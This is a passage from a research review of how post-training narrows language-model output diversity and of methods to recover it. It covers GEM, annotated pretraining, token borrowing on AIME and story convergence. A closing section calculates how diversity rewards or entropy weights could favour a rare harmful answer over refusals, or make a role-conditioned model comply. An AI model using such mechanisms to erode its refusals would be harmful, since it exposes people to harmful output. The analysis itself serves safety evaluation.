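Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the narrowing in both fully tuned Olmo 3 lines, so changes to later stages may come too late. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) change the supervised stage in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. If the training text is "I like coffee", ordinary training keeps lowering the probability of every other word after "I like", including "tea". The simplest version of their method, GEM, lowers the probability of only the most likely competing word and stops once "coffee" is the most likely word.

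Suppose four possible words have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the training text uses the third. Ordinary training pushes that word toward 100 per cent, while the simple version of GEM stops when it reaches about 30 per cent. Software that always takes the most likely word will then choose correctly, but sampling at a temperature of 1 will pick a different word about 70 per cent of the time. This is a problem only if some of the other words are errors rather than valid alternatives.

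Li, Chen and colleagues report that the full GEM algorithm performs comparably to ordinary fine-tuning in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With repeated sampling, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5 points higher in chat and 8 points higher in programming when trained with GEM, and it often needed half as many samples to match the usual method. GEM also reduced the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning by 83 per cent.

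*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tests a method that begins earlier, in pretraining. The model pretrains on documents paired with descriptions of their meaning, and fine-tuning then preserves the spread of those descriptions. For stories, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its tuned version, with no loss on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Under ordinary fine-tuning, larger models lost more variety. The method looks promising for new models, but a developer can't use it to repair an existing one without going back to pretraining.

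### Taking a few tokens from the trained model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the narrowing a model needs to gain accuracy. They ran the Qwen3 4B base model alongside a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models' most likely tokens differed, which happened at about 4 per cent of positions. At those positions they used the trained model's choice.

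The table gives results on 120 AIME problems. The openings come from a separate run with 16 answers per problem.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | Different openings in 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26% | 31.02% | 61.64% | 15.6 |
| Trained model | 19.77% | 39.41% | 61.40% | 3.2 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.98% | 41.69% | 67.50% | 9.7 |

The combination kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and solved about seven more problems than the trained model within 256 attempts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that lead is 0.8 to 11 points. Its lead over the base model is less certain because the confidence interval for that comparison includes zero. Generating 92 per cent of answers entirely with the trained model and the rest entirely with the base model gave the same pass@1 but a pass@256 of only 61.45 per cent. Qwen3 8B showed a similar pattern.

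Part of the narrowing did help. Every combined answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and making the base model start that way recovered 35 per cent of the gain in pass@1. Most of the remaining gain came from choosing better tokens, and little of it from lower randomness. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening but used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, pass@1 reached only 14.7 per cent.

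They caution that their results don't establish lost diversity as the cause of the difference in coverage. The combined answers did contain more distinct final results than the trained model's (8.8 against 8.0 out of 16), but each problem has only one correct result, so the extra ones are mistakes. The comparison also counts attempts rather than compute, and the combination has to run two models at every step. The experiment is useful for locating the gain, but the combination takes a lot of compute to answer questions.

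### Stories that still follow the same pattern

Unlike maths, fiction has no clear test of whether useful variety survived, and a method can succeed on the usual scores while the stories remain much the same. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, gives an example in which stories' emotional arcs (how the mood rises and falls) and openings converged. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies hidden preferences in the reward.

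Sample stories from Slocum and colleagues suggest how this can happen. They asked for two sentences about a doctor and a close family member. Both DPO stories are about a Dr Amelia and her ailing father. With separate weights, the doctors are Alanna and Emma and the relatives are a mother and a sister, but both stories still show a distressed doctor sitting with a seriously ill relative. Two examples prove little, but embedding distance would probably rise because of the new names and relatives, without reflecting the repeated situation.

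The workshop result weakens claims that these methods have restored coverage in creative writing. It isn't evidence that wider coverage lowers quality, since a reward can favour one emotional arc without that arc being better. A direct test of the methods would label the plots, moods and openings of the generated stories and compare them with those in stories written by people.

### Refusals and rare failures

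Training that preserves variety can also preserve bad outputs, and a diversity reward can even encourage them. Suppose a Darling-style method draws eight answers to a harmful request, seven refusals and one harmful answer. Each refusal differs from only one of the other seven answers, so its diversity score is 1/7, while the harmful answer scores 1. If the quality score is 1 for a refusal and 0.2 for the harmful answer, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of about 0.14 and 0.2, so training would favour the harmful answer. Giving the harmful answer a quality score of zero would prevent this, as it does for wrong answers in maths, and so would a threshold that the harmful answer failed to pass.

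Separate penalty weights carry a different risk, which is that they can make a model refuse less often. Suppose an ordinary DPO model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000. If refusing and complying are each treated as a single answer, doubling the entropy weight raises the compliance rate from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. An average quality score on ordinary requests would not show this change.

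These failures are calculated rather than observed, but the published tests do little to rule them out. The main experiments on separate weights, Darling and numbered roles measured general quality and, in some cases, truthfulness or instruction following, but not refusals or the rate of rare harmful outputs. The token-replacement experiment covered only maths, and the preliminary test of stance-distribution matching covered only views and reward. So there is fairly good evidence that variety can return without lowering average quality, but little evidence that it can return without more rare failures.

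In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) address safety while preparing the training data. They sample answers from both the base and the tuned model, and have the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers. They then filter all the candidates for safety and instruction following before choosing the DPO pairs that favour variety. Filtering first is sensible because only answers that pass can be favoured for being different. However, a harmful answer that the filter misses may look unusual and end up as the preferred one.

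A direct check would take thousands of samples from both the ordinary and the diversity-trained model, using prompts where behaviour should not vary, such as harmful requests and simple facts, and count the failures. A model with numbered roles needs to be tested with and without the role line, because it might refuse a request in its ordinary mode but comply in role 5.
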